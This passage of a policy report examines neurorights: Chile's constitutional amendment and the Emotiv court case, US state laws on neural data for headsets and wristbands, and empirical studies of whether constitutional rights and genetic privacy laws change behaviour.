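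The judges reasoned that brain activity used to be entirely private and only doctors dealt with it, so a public authority should examine products like the Insight headset before anyone sells them. Emotiv had sold the Insight without such an examination and lacked a required customs certificate. The court concluded that the company had violated Girardi's rights to physical and mental integrity and to privacy.

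The court's orders were narrower than this reasoning might suggest. It ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's recordings without further formalities. It also ordered the public health institute and the customs service to evaluate the headset and take whatever steps the law required. It did not order Emotiv to rewrite its privacy policy or suspend sales, the two requests that would have affected other customers.

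### Would older law have been enough?

Critics of neurorights make two separate claims of redundancy, one of which concerns the amendment as a whole. Belisario and colleagues note that in 2021 Chile already had constitutional rights to mental integrity, privacy and data protection, along with laws on medical consent, research and personal data. In their view, a technology that could read thoughts would threaten the existing right to privacy but would not create a new right, just as a new weapon does not change what the right to life means. They want courts to apply the existing rights to new devices.

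The other claim is that the amendment made no difference to this case. Pino Pino argues that the Supreme Court mentioned the new paragraph without interpreting it or using it to decide anything, and that the dispute was really about personal data. The evidence on this claim is unusually good, because two courts considered the same facts within three months and only one relied on the amendment.

The deletion order was redundant. The appeals court had already ordered deletion without finding a breach of any constitutional right, and Emotiv had said it was willing to comply. A request from Girardi might have been enough.

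The ruling on research consent also rested on an older statute, Law 20.120, which the court could have applied in the same way had Chile never amended its constitution. This ruling had wider implications than the deletion, because a company that had to get a signed document from every user whose recordings it studied could not rely on a box that customers tick during setup. Belisario and colleagues object that the court never explained how a law written for research centers supervised by ethics committees would work for a company that sells headsets.

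The amendment probably influenced the demand for an official examination before sale, because no existing law seems to have required one. The health institute had told the appeals court that the headset needed neither authorization nor registration, and Belisario and colleagues complain that the Supreme Court never identified a legal basis for giving the institute this new task. The customs certificate can't explain the demand either, since it was an ordinary import requirement.

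The amendment may also explain why the court heard the case so sympathetically. Pino Pino thinks the judges were lax about the usual requirement of a concrete injury. They also disregarded the principle that people may not contradict their own earlier conduct, although Girardi, a doctor, had accepted the terms and then objected to them. Pino Pino suggests that the court may have gone ahead because of the amendment. This seems to conflict with his view that the court only mentioned it, but a provision can influence a judgment without being its formal basis, by persuading judges that a complaint deserves their attention.

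Defenders of the amendment doubt that the older data law, Law 19.628, was adequate. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues call it obsolete. The law protects only data that relate to an identifiable person. Brain recordings often can't be traced to anyone when a company collects them, but they may become traceable when combined with other information. The law also gives extra protection to sensitive data, but its list of these does not mention neural data. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues add that Emotiv told users little about how it might use their recordings, and that the data it called anonymous were pseudonymous, so someone might still work out whose they were.

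Yet they accept that the Supreme Court could have classified neural data as sensitive simply by interpreting the old law. Lawyers in Europe did the same with genetic data before European legislation mentioned it. This concession helps the critics, at least where a court is willing to interpret the law broadly.

The article from Stanford Law School offers a better defense. It concedes that privacy and data-protection law might have supported the deletion, but argues that the amendment gives information derived from brain activity its own constitutional status, which those laws don't. That status would matter most where data law doesn't apply, for instance if a company kept a profile inferred from brain recordings but claimed that it no longer related to an identifiable person. It would also make the protection harder for an ordinary majority in Congress to remove. The Emotiv case did not test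 this, because the judgment deals most clearly with stored recordings and hardly addresses the scores and inferences that software derives from them.

How well the 1999 law works in practice also matters. Congress had been discussing a new data-protection law since 2017, modelled on European standards and with an agency to supervise it. Chile published the result, Law 21.719, in December 2024, with effect from 1 December 2026. The critics may be right that a general data law is the proper place to protect brain data, but the 1999 law was the only one Girardi could use.

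### What happened after the judgment

The health institute examined the headset as the court had asked, and reported in March 2024 that the Insight was not a medical device. Under Chilean health rules, this depends on what a product is for, regardless of whether it measures brain waves. Emotiv marketed the Insight for research and personal use and did not claim that it could diagnose or treat disease, so the institute had no ordinary power over it. A formal resolution on the headset's status followed in May.

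The institute had told the appeals court essentially the same thing before the judgment. The Supreme Court wanted an authority to examine brain-reading products before sale, but it chose the institute, which could act only on medical products, and the constitutional amendment could not by itself change the institute's powers. The part of the judgment that relied most on the amendment therefore had the least effect. A court may still intervene if another user complains, but companies have no regulator to consult before they launch a consumer headset.

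An implementing law could fill that gap. The bill for one, Boletín 13.828-19, dates from 2020, like the amendment. During the debate on the amendment, Senator Guillier warned that the bill would be the more difficult of the two because there were no foreign models to copy. He wanted the law to treat neural data like organs, so that anyone using the data would need the kind of free and informed consent required for a transplant.

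The bill has passed the Senate but not the Chamber of Deputies. Belisario and colleagues thought it was unlikely to revive because the president had not renewed its urgency, a procedure for speeding a bill through Congress. They were perhaps too pessimistic, since a committee of the Chamber heard presentations on the bill in early April 2026 and scheduled a session with Yuste and other experts for the following week. Congress also took up newer subjects. In July 2026 the Chamber gave initial approval to a separate bill on "digital integrity" with 128 votes in favor, as Cooperativa's *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA* (2026) reported.

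Those hearings took place about five and a half years after the bill was introduced. Such a delay would be expected if broad principles are easy to agree on but detailed duties are not.

### Patients who cannot consent

The detail has also attracted more serious opposition than the principle did. Belisario and colleagues report that critics of the bill objected to it in 2021, mainly on behalf of patients. The bill would require explicit consent before anyone uses neurotechnology on a person, and would prohibit brain-computer interfaces for patients who can't give it. Some of these patients can't speak or move, and an interface may be their only way to communicate. For them the prohibition would mean isolation and total dependence, and their families would lose the chance to talk to them.

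The bill's broad definition of neurotechnology makes the problem worse. The definition could include electroconvulsive therapy and deep brain stimulation, which are sometimes the only remaining options for people with severe psychiatric or neurological illness. It might also include the nervous system monitoring that anesthetists and neurosurgeons rely on during operations, and spinal cord stimulation for chronic pain. Someone who arrives at a hospital unconscious after a stroke or a serious head injury can't consent, and doctors may have little time to find someone who can consent on the patient's behalf.

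Critics compare the bill with Law 20.584 of 2012, which regulates informed consent in health care. Belisario and colleagues treat that law as a warning that excessively strict rules can do irreparable damage to research and medical practice. They give no figures for abandoned studies or missed treatments, so the comparison shows that Chilean lawyers have seen this kind of risk before, but not how large it would be under this bill.

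The bill's supporters can reply that better drafting would solve most of this. Girardi's own January 2021 proposal would have accepted consent from a patient's representative, and Law 20.120 already lets a legally entitled person consent to research on someone else's behalf. The senators behind the amendment also praised cochlear implants, stimulators for Parkinson's disease and technology for people with motor disabilities, so they evidently did not intend to keep such treatments from patients. But a representative is little help in an emergency, so the bill would need an explicit exception for urgent care. It would also need a narrower definition of neurotechnology. The Chamber could still add both.

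The dispute makes weakening the amendment look more sensible. The original text would have banned anyone from using technology to alter a person's mental integrity without "due consent", and would have put that ban in the constitution, where an error is much harder to correct than in an ordinary law. It left the conditions for consent to a later statute, but until Congress passed one, a hospital treating an unconscious patient might have had to ask a court what the ban allowed.

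López-Silva raises a problem that better consent rules would not solve. He imagines a future in which doctors can reprogram the brain precisely, and a patient who gives fully informed consent then suffers severe psychological harm. A right that depends on consent offers that patient little, because nobody acted without permission. He also objects to giving the brain its own legal protection, since emotions and freedom belong to a whole person and not to an organ.

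Belisario and colleagues prefer technical guidelines and regulatory sandboxes, limited trials in which an authority can adjust the rules as it learns. Chile's economy and science ministries already use sandboxes for AI. Such rules are easy to revise, as Collingridge would have wanted, but they depend on an authority with power over the product. The health institute's finding leaves it unclear which authority would have that power over a consumer headset.

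### What a single case can show

The Emotiv case alone shows that an early right can work in court before an implementing law exists. The claimant relied on a constitutional paragraph less than two years old, and Chile's highest court ruled in his favor against a foreign company. Predictions that judges would ignore the amendment were therefore wrong.

The case is much weaker evidence about the effect on companies. The judgment required Emotiv to erase one customer's data but let it keep storing other customers' recordings in its cloud as long as it met existing legal requirements. Even if the company changed its terms or its headset after August 2023, the judgment would be only one possible cause. Emotiv sells in many countries and already claimed to follow European rules, so it might have revised its terms for customers elsewhere. Determining whether constitutional rights usually change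 behavior would require studies that compare many countries.

The plaintiff, Girardi, had proposed the amendment, understood the technology better than most customers and had a political interest in winning. Belisario and colleagues describe the lawsuit as theater intended to lend legitimacy to the pending bill, though they admit it was effective. Lawyers often choose a plaintiff to test a law, and the resulting judgment is no less valid. But a lawsuit by such a plaintiff provides almost no evidence of how often people feel harmed by brain-reading products, or of whether an ordinary customer would go to court over recordings the company was willing to delete.

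A more informative case would involve a customer with no connection to the amendment and a company that refused to cooperate. Ideally, it would concern a score or profile that software had inferred from the customer's brain activity and that the company no longer linked to a name. Data-protection law might well not protect that customer, and the judges would then have to decide what the words "information that comes from it" require.

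## Comparing the texts with the devices: US state neural-data laws

Chile declared a right first and left the rules for later. Most US states that protect brain recordings instead added neural data to an existing privacy statute, which already set out duties and an enforcer. Colorado did this in April 2024, California in September 2024, and Montana and Connecticut in 2025. Vermont included neural data in its first general privacy law in June 2026. Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* (2026) counted those five laws in July, when Delaware's bill was still awaiting a signature. The governor signed it on 2 September, according to the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026).

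The early votes were almost as lopsided as Chile's. The Neurorights Foundation's *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* lists votes of 38 to 0 and 76 to 0 in California, one vote against in Colorado, and one against in Montana. Connecticut had 17 votes against, but its bill was longer and neural data was one item in it.

The definitions vary much more than the votes. *State Neural Data Laws, Summer 2025* (Spivack and Victory, 2025) sets out the first four laws side by side. Delaware and Vermont have since added two more variations. All of these states except Montana add neural data to a list of "sensitive" data, such as genetic data and precise location, that companies must treat more carefully than a name or an email address.

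| State and starting date | What the definition covers | What the company must do | Who falls outside | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, August 2024 | Measurements of the "central or peripheral nervous systems", as part of a wider category of data used "for identification purposes" | Get consent before processing | Companies with data on 100,000 people or fewer, unless they profit from selling data on at least 25,000 | Attorney general and district attorneys |
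| California, January 2025 | Measurements of the "central or peripheral nervous system" that are "not inferred from nonneural information" | Let people limit the use of their data, if the company uses it to infer characteristics about them | Businesses with revenue of $25 million or less that don't trade in data on a large scale | State privacy agency and attorney general |
| Montana, October 2025 | Data from neurotechnology or from measuring either nervous system, but not "downstream physical effects of neural activity" | Get express consent, and separate consent for research, marketing, sale or transfer to others | Companies that handle no genetic data; medical providers; some research | Attorney general |
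| Connecticut, July 2026 | Information "generated by measuring the activity of an individual's central nervous system" | Get consent to process and consent to sell; write a risk assessment | Medical data under federal privacy law; there is no minimum size for companies with sensitive data | Attorney general |
| Delaware, January 2027 | "Neural data", and inferences that reveal anything on the sensitive list | Get consent and keep to proportionate purposes; sell only where the user's chosen product strictly requires it | Most companies with data on fewer than 10,000 residents; medical data | State department of justice |
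| Vermont, January 2028 | The same words as Connecticut | Get consent and keep to necessary purposes; get consent to sell; write a risk assessment | Most companies with sensitive data on fewer than 3,000 residents; medical providers; some research | Attorney general |

### Three devices, six definitions

Imagine a large electronics company that sells three products in all six states:

- an EEG headband that scores how well the wearer is concentrating
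- a wristband that reads nerve signals on their way to the hand muscles, so that the wearer can move a cursor by twitching a finger
- a headset whose cameras follow the wearer's eyes and produce the same kind of attention score as the headband

The company does no genetic testing and doesn't use the data to identify anyone.

| State | EEG headband | Wristband | Eye-movement headset |
|---|---|---|---|
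| Colorado | Probably not covered, because the company identifies nobody | Probably not, for the same reason | No |
| California | Yes, because the company infers something about the wearer | Arguably, but only if the company infers something about the wearer | No |
| Montana | The data qualify, but the company probably doesn't | Doubtful, and the company probably doesn't qualify | No |
| Connecticut | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
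| Delaware | Yes | Depends on whether "neural data" includes the peripheral nerves | Only if the score reveals something on the sensitive list, such as a health condition |
| Vermont | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |

Two of the four laws now in force probably don't protect users of EEG headbands, the product these legislators most obviously had in mind.

Colorado's legislature placed neural data inside "biological data", which covers measurements of the body only if a company uses them, or intends to, for identification. Victory (2025), in *The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem*, points out that companies don't currently identify people this way, so the law may apply to very few products. But under the statute, biological data "includes neural data" without qualification, and a court might take that to mean all neural data.

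Even on the strict reading, Colorado's law could matter later. Tech Policy Press' *Brain Privacy Rights Are Not Enough* warns that brain data can identify a person. If headset makers started using brain waves to log customers in, they would immediately need consent in Colorado. So would a company that recognized customers by their eye movements, since biological data includes measurements of any bodily function.

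Montana's gap looks like an accident. Legislators amended a genetic privacy act to cover neural data but kept its definition of the companies it binds, which are those that sell genetic tests to consumers or handle genetic data. Victory suspects they may have kept the definition unintentionally. The gap matters because Montana's duties are among the strictest. Companies covered by the act must name any third party that receives the data, and can't store the data in a country the federal government treats as a foreign adversary. The legislature could fix the gap with a short amendment, an advantage of using an ordinary statute.

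### Where the nerves end

How a state law treats the wristband depends on which part of the nervous system the device measures. The central nervous system is the brain and spinal cord, and the peripheral nervous system is the network of nerves that connects them to the rest of the body. Connecticut and Vermont protect only measurements of the central nervous system. Victory doubts that anyone can fully separate data from the two systems.

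The wristband is hard to classify under these laws. Such wristbands generally work by electromyography, which picks up the electrical activity of muscle, and software then works out what the nerves were doing. The nerve cells that move the hand begin in the spinal cord, so a customer's lawyer in Connecticut could argue that a record of their firing measures central nervous system activity. Even in California, the company's lawyer could argue that muscle activity is "nonneural information", so the company has only inferred the nerve signal and the state's definition excludes it. The company's case is stronger still in Montana, where the statute lists "motor activity" among the excluded physical effects.

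California adds the condition that its stricter rules apply only when a company uses sensitive data to infer characteristics about a person. Using a wearer's signals to move a cursor doesn't require such an inference, but using the same signals to detect a tremor does.

Nearly all the state laws leave out the eye-movement headset, although an advertiser could learn exactly the same thing from its score as from the headband's. California excludes inferences from nonneural information, and Montana excludes pupil dilation and motor activity by name. Connecticut and Vermont have no such exclusion, but it would be a stretch to call filming someone's eyes "measuring" the brain. EBRAINS's *Mind Your Mind Guide* (2026) notes that UNESCO uses a broader term, "indirect neural data", for information from eye tracking, heart rate and facial expressions.

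A company that wants to avoid asking for consent could therefore replace its electrodes with cameras. The law would then have changed the technology without protecting anyone, which is the usual objection to technology-specific rules. It would also be hard to prove that the law caused the switch, because cameras may be cheaper than electrodes or more comfortable to wear.

### Why the definitions stop at the nerves

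The boundary has a political explanation as well as a scientific one. The Neurorights Foundation, which worked on the laws in Colorado, California and Montana, advises other states not to cover data that companies infer from nonneural sensors. It reports that all four of the early states considered and rejected this broader approach. It argues that such data are much less sensitive and that companies with an interest in each type are ready to oppose regulation.

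This is fairly direct support for the theory that rights are easiest to enact before an industry exists to fight them. Companies already earn money from heart rates and eye movements, but few depended on brain recordings in 2024. But the foundation has a reason to stress how hopeless the wider definition was, since it had chosen the narrower one. It also cites the American Medical Association, whose delegates voted in June 2025 to oppose extending the definition to inferred data.

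But Delaware's law makes the wider approach look more workable. According to Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation*, the law treats inferences from any data as sensitive when a company uses them "to reveal or identify" a sensitive category. If the eye-movement headset's maker labeled a customer as having an attention disorder, the label would reveal a health condition, and the company would need consent whatever sensor it had used. An ordinary attention score probably wouldn't count as sensitive, because attention is not on Delaware's list of sensitive categories.

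### What older law already gave people

Some of the rights in these laws are redundant. The Neurorights Foundation credits California's law with letting people delete and correct their neural data and opt out of its sale. Californians already had those rights over any information that a business could reasonably link to them, which would include the recordings in a customer's headset account. The 2024 amendment added the right to limit how a company uses the data for inferences. This is weaker than a consent rule, since the company can use the data until the customer objects.

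Colorado and Connecticut added more, at least for the companies their laws cover, because those companies must ask for consent first. Vermont had no general privacy law, so its residents will gain the whole set of rights at once.

Vermont's text less clearly covers conclusions that software draws from a recording. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to consumer data privacy and online surveillance* (2026) lists "genetic or biometric data or information derived therefrom" as sensitive data, but for the brain it lists only "neural data". A headband maker could argue that legislators deliberately left out information derived from neural data, since they included it for genetic and biometric data. A customer could answer that an attention score is still information generated by measuring the brain. Chile's phrase "information that comes from it" left the same question open.

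The same act excludes people acting as employees. A driver who buys an EEG headband for himself has rights against the maker, but a driver whose employer makes him wear one at work probably doesn't. A 2026 California bill, AB 1883, would have prohibited workplace surveillance tools that collect neural data, according to Cooley (2026).

### Could these duties change a product?

A consent requirement by itself is likely to produce compliance only on paper. Vermont's law is meant to prevent the worst of this. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent, and neither does an agreement the company obtains through a deliberately manipulative design.

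Vermont also requires the processing to be "reasonably necessary" for the purposes for which the company collected the data, even when the customer has agreed. The law firm Cooley expects this to disrupt companies that plan to make money from recordings in other ways (*From Maple to Mind Taps*, 2026). A company that collects brain data for a meditation app couldn't simply reuse it to produce advertising insights or license it to drug researchers. If Cooley is right, the rule would change what companies sell.

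Cooley also notes that a company might be able to get around it by listing advertising among its purposes from the start, then arguing that advertising is necessary to those purposes. This seems plausible because the Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* (2026) describes the requirement as procedural and tied to the purposes that the company itself discloses. The act also has an exception for using data internally to improve products, which may allow a headband maker to train its own attention software on customers' recordings. Much will depend on how the attorney general reads these provisions.

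Delaware's rule on sales is harder to draft around. From January 2027, a company can sell sensitive data only if the sale is strictly necessary to provide something the customer asked for. It must also get consent and keep a record of that consent for five years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act*. A headband can measure concentration without an advertiser buying the recordings, so it is hard to see how such a sale could qualify. Of the duties in the six laws, this one seems the most likely to restrict what companies do. Other states are moving the same way with sensitive data in general. Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026) describes a trend toward banning some sales regardless of consent.

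The laws may also encourage a design they don't require. Most of the duties fall on companies that control or process data, so a maker whose headbands keep every recording on the device, where the company can't access it, would probably have much less to do to comply. Farahany recommends this design.

### Vermont's other law

Vermont also enacted rights without any rules, which allows a comparison within one state. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), known as H.814, became law on 18 May, about a month before the privacy act. It recognizes six rights, including freedom of thought and "mental and neural data privacy", but defines none of them and imposes no duties on companies.

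The bill originally would have let individuals sue and would have prohibited devices from bypassing a person's conscious decisions without consent. Cooley reports that legislators removed all of its operative provisions. They left an instruction for an advisory council on AI to recommend protections and definitions by 15 January 2027.

H.814 therefore resembles Dwyer's symbolic legislation more closely than Chile's amendment does. It gives a headset company no duties beyond those in the privacy act. The declaration could still have some influence if a judge uses it to interpret an unclear word in another statute, much as Chile's Supreme Court drew on its new constitutional paragraph in the Emotiv case. But H.814 contains no remedy like the one available to Chileans, who can go to court over the constitutional right that includes their paragraph.

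### Contracts and enforcement so far

The Neurorights Foundation's 2024 review is the best baseline for measuring any change in company behavior. It found that 29 of 30 user agreements gave the company full rights over the data. The sample probably covered much of the industry, since Pauzauskie (2024) counted at least 30 unregulated consumer devices that collected EEG or similar data.

Contracts show what companies have reserved the right to do. Companies may never use some of the rights a cautious lawyer reserved for them, and may carelessly share data in ways their contracts don't mention. The foundation was also campaigning for legislation, so it had a reason to read vague clauses harshly, but the result was so lopsided that a few harsh readings wouldn't change the overall finding.

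The more serious limit is that the review describes a single moment. A repeat would be most informative if it also covered agreements from a country with no such law. Comparing US states may not help much, because Vermont's act lets a company use one general privacy notice for all its customers if the notice meets Vermont's standard. People in states without a law may therefore see the same text.

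Enforcement cases can't settle the matter yet either. By December 2026 Colorado's law had been in force for 28 months, California's for 23, Montana's for 14 and Connecticut's for five. An investigation opened the day Connecticut's law took effect could easily still be confidential. An absence of cases so early could mean that companies are complying well, that officials are indifferent, or that the definitions fit no product on sale. A single case would be more informative, because it would show that at least one attorney general thought the definition applied to a real device.

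Vermont may have few publicly known violations until the middle of 2029, because until then the attorney general can give a company 60 days to correct a violation, and the public may never hear about those that companies correct. Individuals can't sue under the act, although legislators said they would consider allowing private lawsuits if the attorney general lacked the money to enforce the act.

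An Illinois bill of 2026, SB 2994, took the opposite approach and proposed a private right of action, with statutory damages of $2,500 for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional or reckless one. The state's biometric law has already produced many lawsuits. Cooley counted nine neural-data bills in six states in the first six weeks of 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* (2026) found that their sponsors variously treated neural data as consumer, health, employment, biometric or genetic information. The bills therefore gave companies no clear guidance on how to design their next headsets.

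A company might also put off redesigning a product for Connecticut if it expects Congress to pass the SECURE Data Act. EPIC's *Delaware Expands Privacy Law, Charting Path for Other States* (2026) warns that this proposed federal law would prevent states from enacting stronger protections.

### Regulating the source or the use

José M. Muñoz, who submitted a brief in the Emotiv case, thinks legislators should have based these laws on how neural data is used rather than on its source. In The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026), he argues that laws based on use can protect basic researchers without halting science. The World Economic Forum (2025) likewise wants regulators to protect people from inferences about their mental and health states, whatever the source of the data.

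The three devices support this view. A rule against firing employees because of an attention score would apply equally to the headband and the eye-movement headset, so companies would gain nothing by switching sensors. Victory adds that heart rate, breathing, perspiration and speech can together reveal a person's emotional state, perhaps better than a direct recording of the nerves. But a definition that covered all nerve signals would be unworkable, because even typing on a keyboard involves them.

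The danger to research depends partly on exemptions, and Vermont and Montana already exempt some studies. But consumer products and science overlap. Pauzauskie notes that hundreds of federally funded studies have used consumer devices. A laboratory that obtains old recordings from a headset company might struggle to tell which rules apply.

A legislature that regulates how an early technology is used can guess the wrong use, just as it can guess the wrong device. Colorado's law, for example, specifies identification, but companies hardly ever use brain data to identify people.

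The main argument for protecting the raw signal is that recordings last. Muñoz himself made a version of this argument in his earlier article for Tech Policy Press, comparing raw brain data to crude oil, which becomes more valuable when refined. Suppose a headband company sells a customer's recordings to a data broker in 2026, and in 2032 new software can find early signs of a brain disease in them. A use-based rule could forbid an insurer to act on the result, but officials would first have to discover the violation, and the broker might be in another country. A rule requiring consent to the original sale could have stopped the recordings from leaving the company.

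Removing names from neural data may not be enough to make it anonymous. Mass General Brigham's *Protecting Brain Data* describes neural data as often harder to de-identify than other health information. Yet Vermont's act does not protect de-identified data if the company takes reasonable measures and promises not to re-identify it. Measures that are reasonable in 2028 may look weak a few years later, as happened with unlabeled tissue samples.

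This argument is persuasive about storing and selling recordings, but it doesn't justify special rules for nerve data. Years of stored voice recordings or eye movements may also become more revealing as software improves. A legislature that accepted the argument would limit how long companies keep any detailed recording of the body.

The two approaches also apply at different moments, so a state can use both. It can restrict the sale of recordings now and restrict harmful inferences whatever their source. Delaware's law comes closest to doing both, but its protection for inferences depends on a list of sensitive categories. The list doesn't name attention, mood or fatigue, which many consumer headsets are marketed as measuring.

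## Statistical studies: constitutional rights and genetic privacy laws

The state neural-data laws are too recent for anyone to measure their effects, but researchers have studied older rights. Some have compared constitutional rights across almost every country since 1946, and two economists have compared US states that passed genetic privacy laws at different times. The constitutional research covers far more places and years, but it concerns how governments behave. The genetic study is more relevant to this report's question because it follows a young technology under different laws.

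### Do constitutional rights change what governments do?

Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg, law professors at Chicago and Virginia, tried to answer this in their book *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020). They describe their data in *Using Large-N Data to Examine the Effect of Constitutional Rights*. Versteeg read every national constitution in force in 1946, along with every later amendment and replacement, and recorded which of more than a hundred rights each one contained. The dataset covers 194 countries up to 2016. Ranked by number of rights, a country near the bottom had 4 in its constitution in 1946 and 24 in 2016, while one near the top went from 38 to 62.

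The book examines eight of these rights, not including privacy. It is harder to measure whether governments respect a right than whether a constitution includes it. Dyevre (2023), in *Empirical Constitutional Studies*, notes that the book relies mainly on scores that other researchers compiled from the annual reports of the US State Department and Amnesty International.

For each right, Chilton and Versteeg made four comparisons, each more demanding than the last. They illustrate them with the right to unionize.

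- They compared countries that had the right with countries that didn't. Those with the right protected workers slightly better, but the two groups differ in many other ways.
- They compared the same countries in the five years before and after adopting the right. Protection improved from the year of adoption.
- They compared those countries with others that left the right unchanged over the same eleven years. Protection rose where countries had adopted the right and gradually fell elsewhere.
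- They repeated that comparison with a regression, a statistical method that estimates the separate contribution of several factors. The right still went with better protection, and chance was an unlikely explanation.

Freedom of religion and the right to form political parties were also associated with better protection. But countries that added free speech, freedom of movement, a ban on torture, or rights to education and healthcare to their constitutions generally treated people much as they had before.

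### Rights with an organization behind them

Chilton and Versteeg, in *Our Theory on How Rights Matter in a Nutshell*, explain the difference by asking who would punish a government for breaking its promise. A government has a near-monopoly on force, so it can ignore a constitutional right unless doing so would hurt it politically. For that to happen, citizens have to agree that the government has crossed a line and then act together. Unions, parties and religious groups help with both because they already have members and need the right in order to operate. People don't have to join anything to speak freely or avoid torture, so these rights often lack an existing organization to defend them.

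Even a well-organized group can't always stop a determined government. Chilton and Versteeg compare constitutional rights to speed bumps because they slow a government down and give its opponents time to respond.

Two survey experiments support part of this explanation, since people are unlikely to protest a violation if learning of it doesn't change their views. Dyevre reports that Turkish respondents' support for a ban on Wikipedia barely changed when they were told it violated their constitution. Americans reacted similarly when researchers told them that torturing terrorist suspects violated the Bill of Rights.

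This is discouraging for a right over brain activity, which people exercise alone. Headset owners have no equivalent of a trade union, and the politician who had proposed Chile's amendment brought the country's best-known case. A campaign group such as the Neurorights Foundation might defend the right, but it would have to recruit supporters specifically to do so. Lawyers might also defend it if a statute let them sue for damages on behalf of many customers.

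The legal scholar Katerina Linos accepts much of the theory but questions how a vague right could help people agree that someone has broken it. Her *Organizational Rights in Times of Crisis* gives the example of a traffic rule telling everyone to drive on whichever side of the road is safest, which would settle few arguments about who broke the rule. Constitutional rights are often less precise than ordinary statutes, so a statute that says exactly what a company must do may succeed where a constitutional declaration fails.

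She also suggests that rights might work slowly. One generation of leaders may repeat the language of rights because others expect it, and the next may grow up believing it. A comparison covering five years after adoption would miss that change. Chilton and Versteeg acknowledge the possibility but point out that the longer the delay, the harder it is to attribute any change to the right. This problem is especially serious for rights adopted before a technology matures, since the technology may take more than five years to arrive.

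The studies also can't prove cause and effect, as Chilton and Versteeg acknowledge. A country may protect unions in its constitution because unions are already gaining power, and their growing power may then improve workers' treatment. Dyevre considers the book the strongest evidence so far on whether constitutional rights work, but wants other researchers to replicate it. Petersen and Chatziathanasiou are more skeptical. In *Empirical research in comparative constitutional law* (2021), they see such work as valuable, for now, mainly because it starts debates about lawyers' assumptions.

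### Broken promises and long lists

An earlier study by David Law and Versteeg, "Sham Constitutions" (2013), measured how well countries kept their constitutional promises. In I-CONnect's *Uganda at 50 and the problem of "sham constitutions"* (2012), Law explains that the worst scores went to countries that promised many rights and respected few of them. Sudan came last, just behind Zimbabwe. A country that promised very little could avoid a bad score however it behaved.

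According to Linos, Law and Versteeg found that governments were better at keeping promises about personal safety and civil freedoms than promises about social, economic and group rights. This is compatible with the later book's finding that constitutional bans on torture made little difference, because a government can keep a promise that didn't change its behavior. It may refrain from torture for reasons unrelated to its constitution. Similarly, a headset company that never planned to sell recordings would comply with a ban on selling them.

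Chilton and Versteeg (2025) argue in *The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation* that adding rights can weaken the ones a country already has. Governments lack the resources to fulfill every right, and rights sometimes conflict, so a long list lets leaders choose the ones they like. Chilton and Versteeg describe how Vladimir Putin's government invoked religious freedom and the protection of children and the family to justify restrictions on free speech.

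A study of 96 new constitutions found that countries whose constitutions were in the top quarter for number of rights later scored about a third of a standard deviation lower on human rights than the others. A standard deviation measures how widely scores typically spread around their average, so the gap is noticeable but not enormous. The researchers acknowledge that they can't establish that the extra rights caused it. Countries that write long lists of rights may be emerging from dictatorship or civil unrest, and might have done badly with a short list too.

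The study has little bearing on Chile's amendment, which added one paragraph to an existing constitution, but is more relevant to proposals for a whole catalog of neurorights. It may also help explain why such proposals pass so easily. Chilton and Versteeg surveyed more than 4,000 people in Chile before the 2022 referendum on a draft constitution with one of the world's longest lists of rights. Most planned to vote against the draft, yet respondents still thought that more rights were better and saw no trade-off between the number of rights and their protection.

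### From governments to companies

An individual right may work better against a company than against a government. A company has no police force or army, and the state can fine it or seize its property if it ignores a court order. The main reason Chilton and Versteeg give for governments ignoring rights therefore applies much less to a headset maker.

But a company often has no duties under a constitutional right until the legislature passes a statute. Chilton and Versteeg note that in most countries the right against discrimination requires the government to prevent discrimination by restaurants, private schools and other private bodies. People then depend on the government to act, unless they can sue a company directly, as they can in Chile. Companies can also ask customers to waive the right, or stop selling in a country whose rules they dislike.

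This research is also harder to apply to early rights. Governments were already censoring newspapers and torturing prisoners when many countries adopted rights against these practices, so researchers could check whether the abuse declined. An early right may be adopted before there is any abuse to count, so a before-and-after comparison would miss any products the law kept off the market.

### Comparing states with and without genetic privacy laws

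Genetic testing avoids part of this problem because a small number of people were already using it. In *Privacy Protection, Personalized Medicine, and Genetic Testing* (*Management Science*, 2018), Amalia Miller of the University of Virginia and Catherine Tucker of MIT studied how state laws affected testing for cancer risk. The laws' timing varied by state, which their project's grant summary on Grantome describes as a natural experiment.

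To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose that in 2000, 4 in every 1,000 people in each of two states have taken a genetic test. One state then passes a consent law. By 2005, the figure has risen to 6 in the state without the law and fallen to 3 in the state with it. The first state's figure rose by 2 and the second's fell by 1, so the law's estimated effect is a reduction of 3 per 1,000. This estimate is right only if testing would have changed by the same amount in both states without the law.

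A 2015 draft of the study, Miller and Tucker's *Privacy Protection, Personalized Medicine and Genetic Testing*, uses federal health surveys from 2000, 2005 and 2010, with 81,543 respondents in all. Only 0.54 percent said they had taken a genetic test for cancer risk. The share rose from 0.38 percent in 2000 to 0.66 percent in 2010, so the technology was still far from widespread. The results therefore depend on the choices of roughly 450 people who took a test.

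Miller and Tucker sorted the state laws into three types, and many states had more than one.

- Consent laws, in seventeen states, required informed consent before someone could perform a genetic test or obtain genetic information. In the published version the authors describe these as rules for notifying people about privacy risks.
- Anti-discrimination laws restricted how employers or insurers could use genetic information.
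- Redisclosure laws gave people control over what happened to the information afterwards. Twenty-seven states required consent before anyone passed it on.

The redisclosure group also includes five states that defined genetic information as personal property: Alaska, Colorado, Florida, Georgia and Louisiana. Alaska defined DNA samples as property too. Oregon, which had dropped its own property clause, is not on the list. Miller and Tucker connect these laws with the economist Ronald Coase's idea that clear ownership lets people bargain over the use of a resource. A hospital that wanted to share a patient's results would have to reach a deal with the patient.

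Their regression has this form:

*T* = *aC* + *bD* + *cR* + *dH* + controls + state effect + year effect + error

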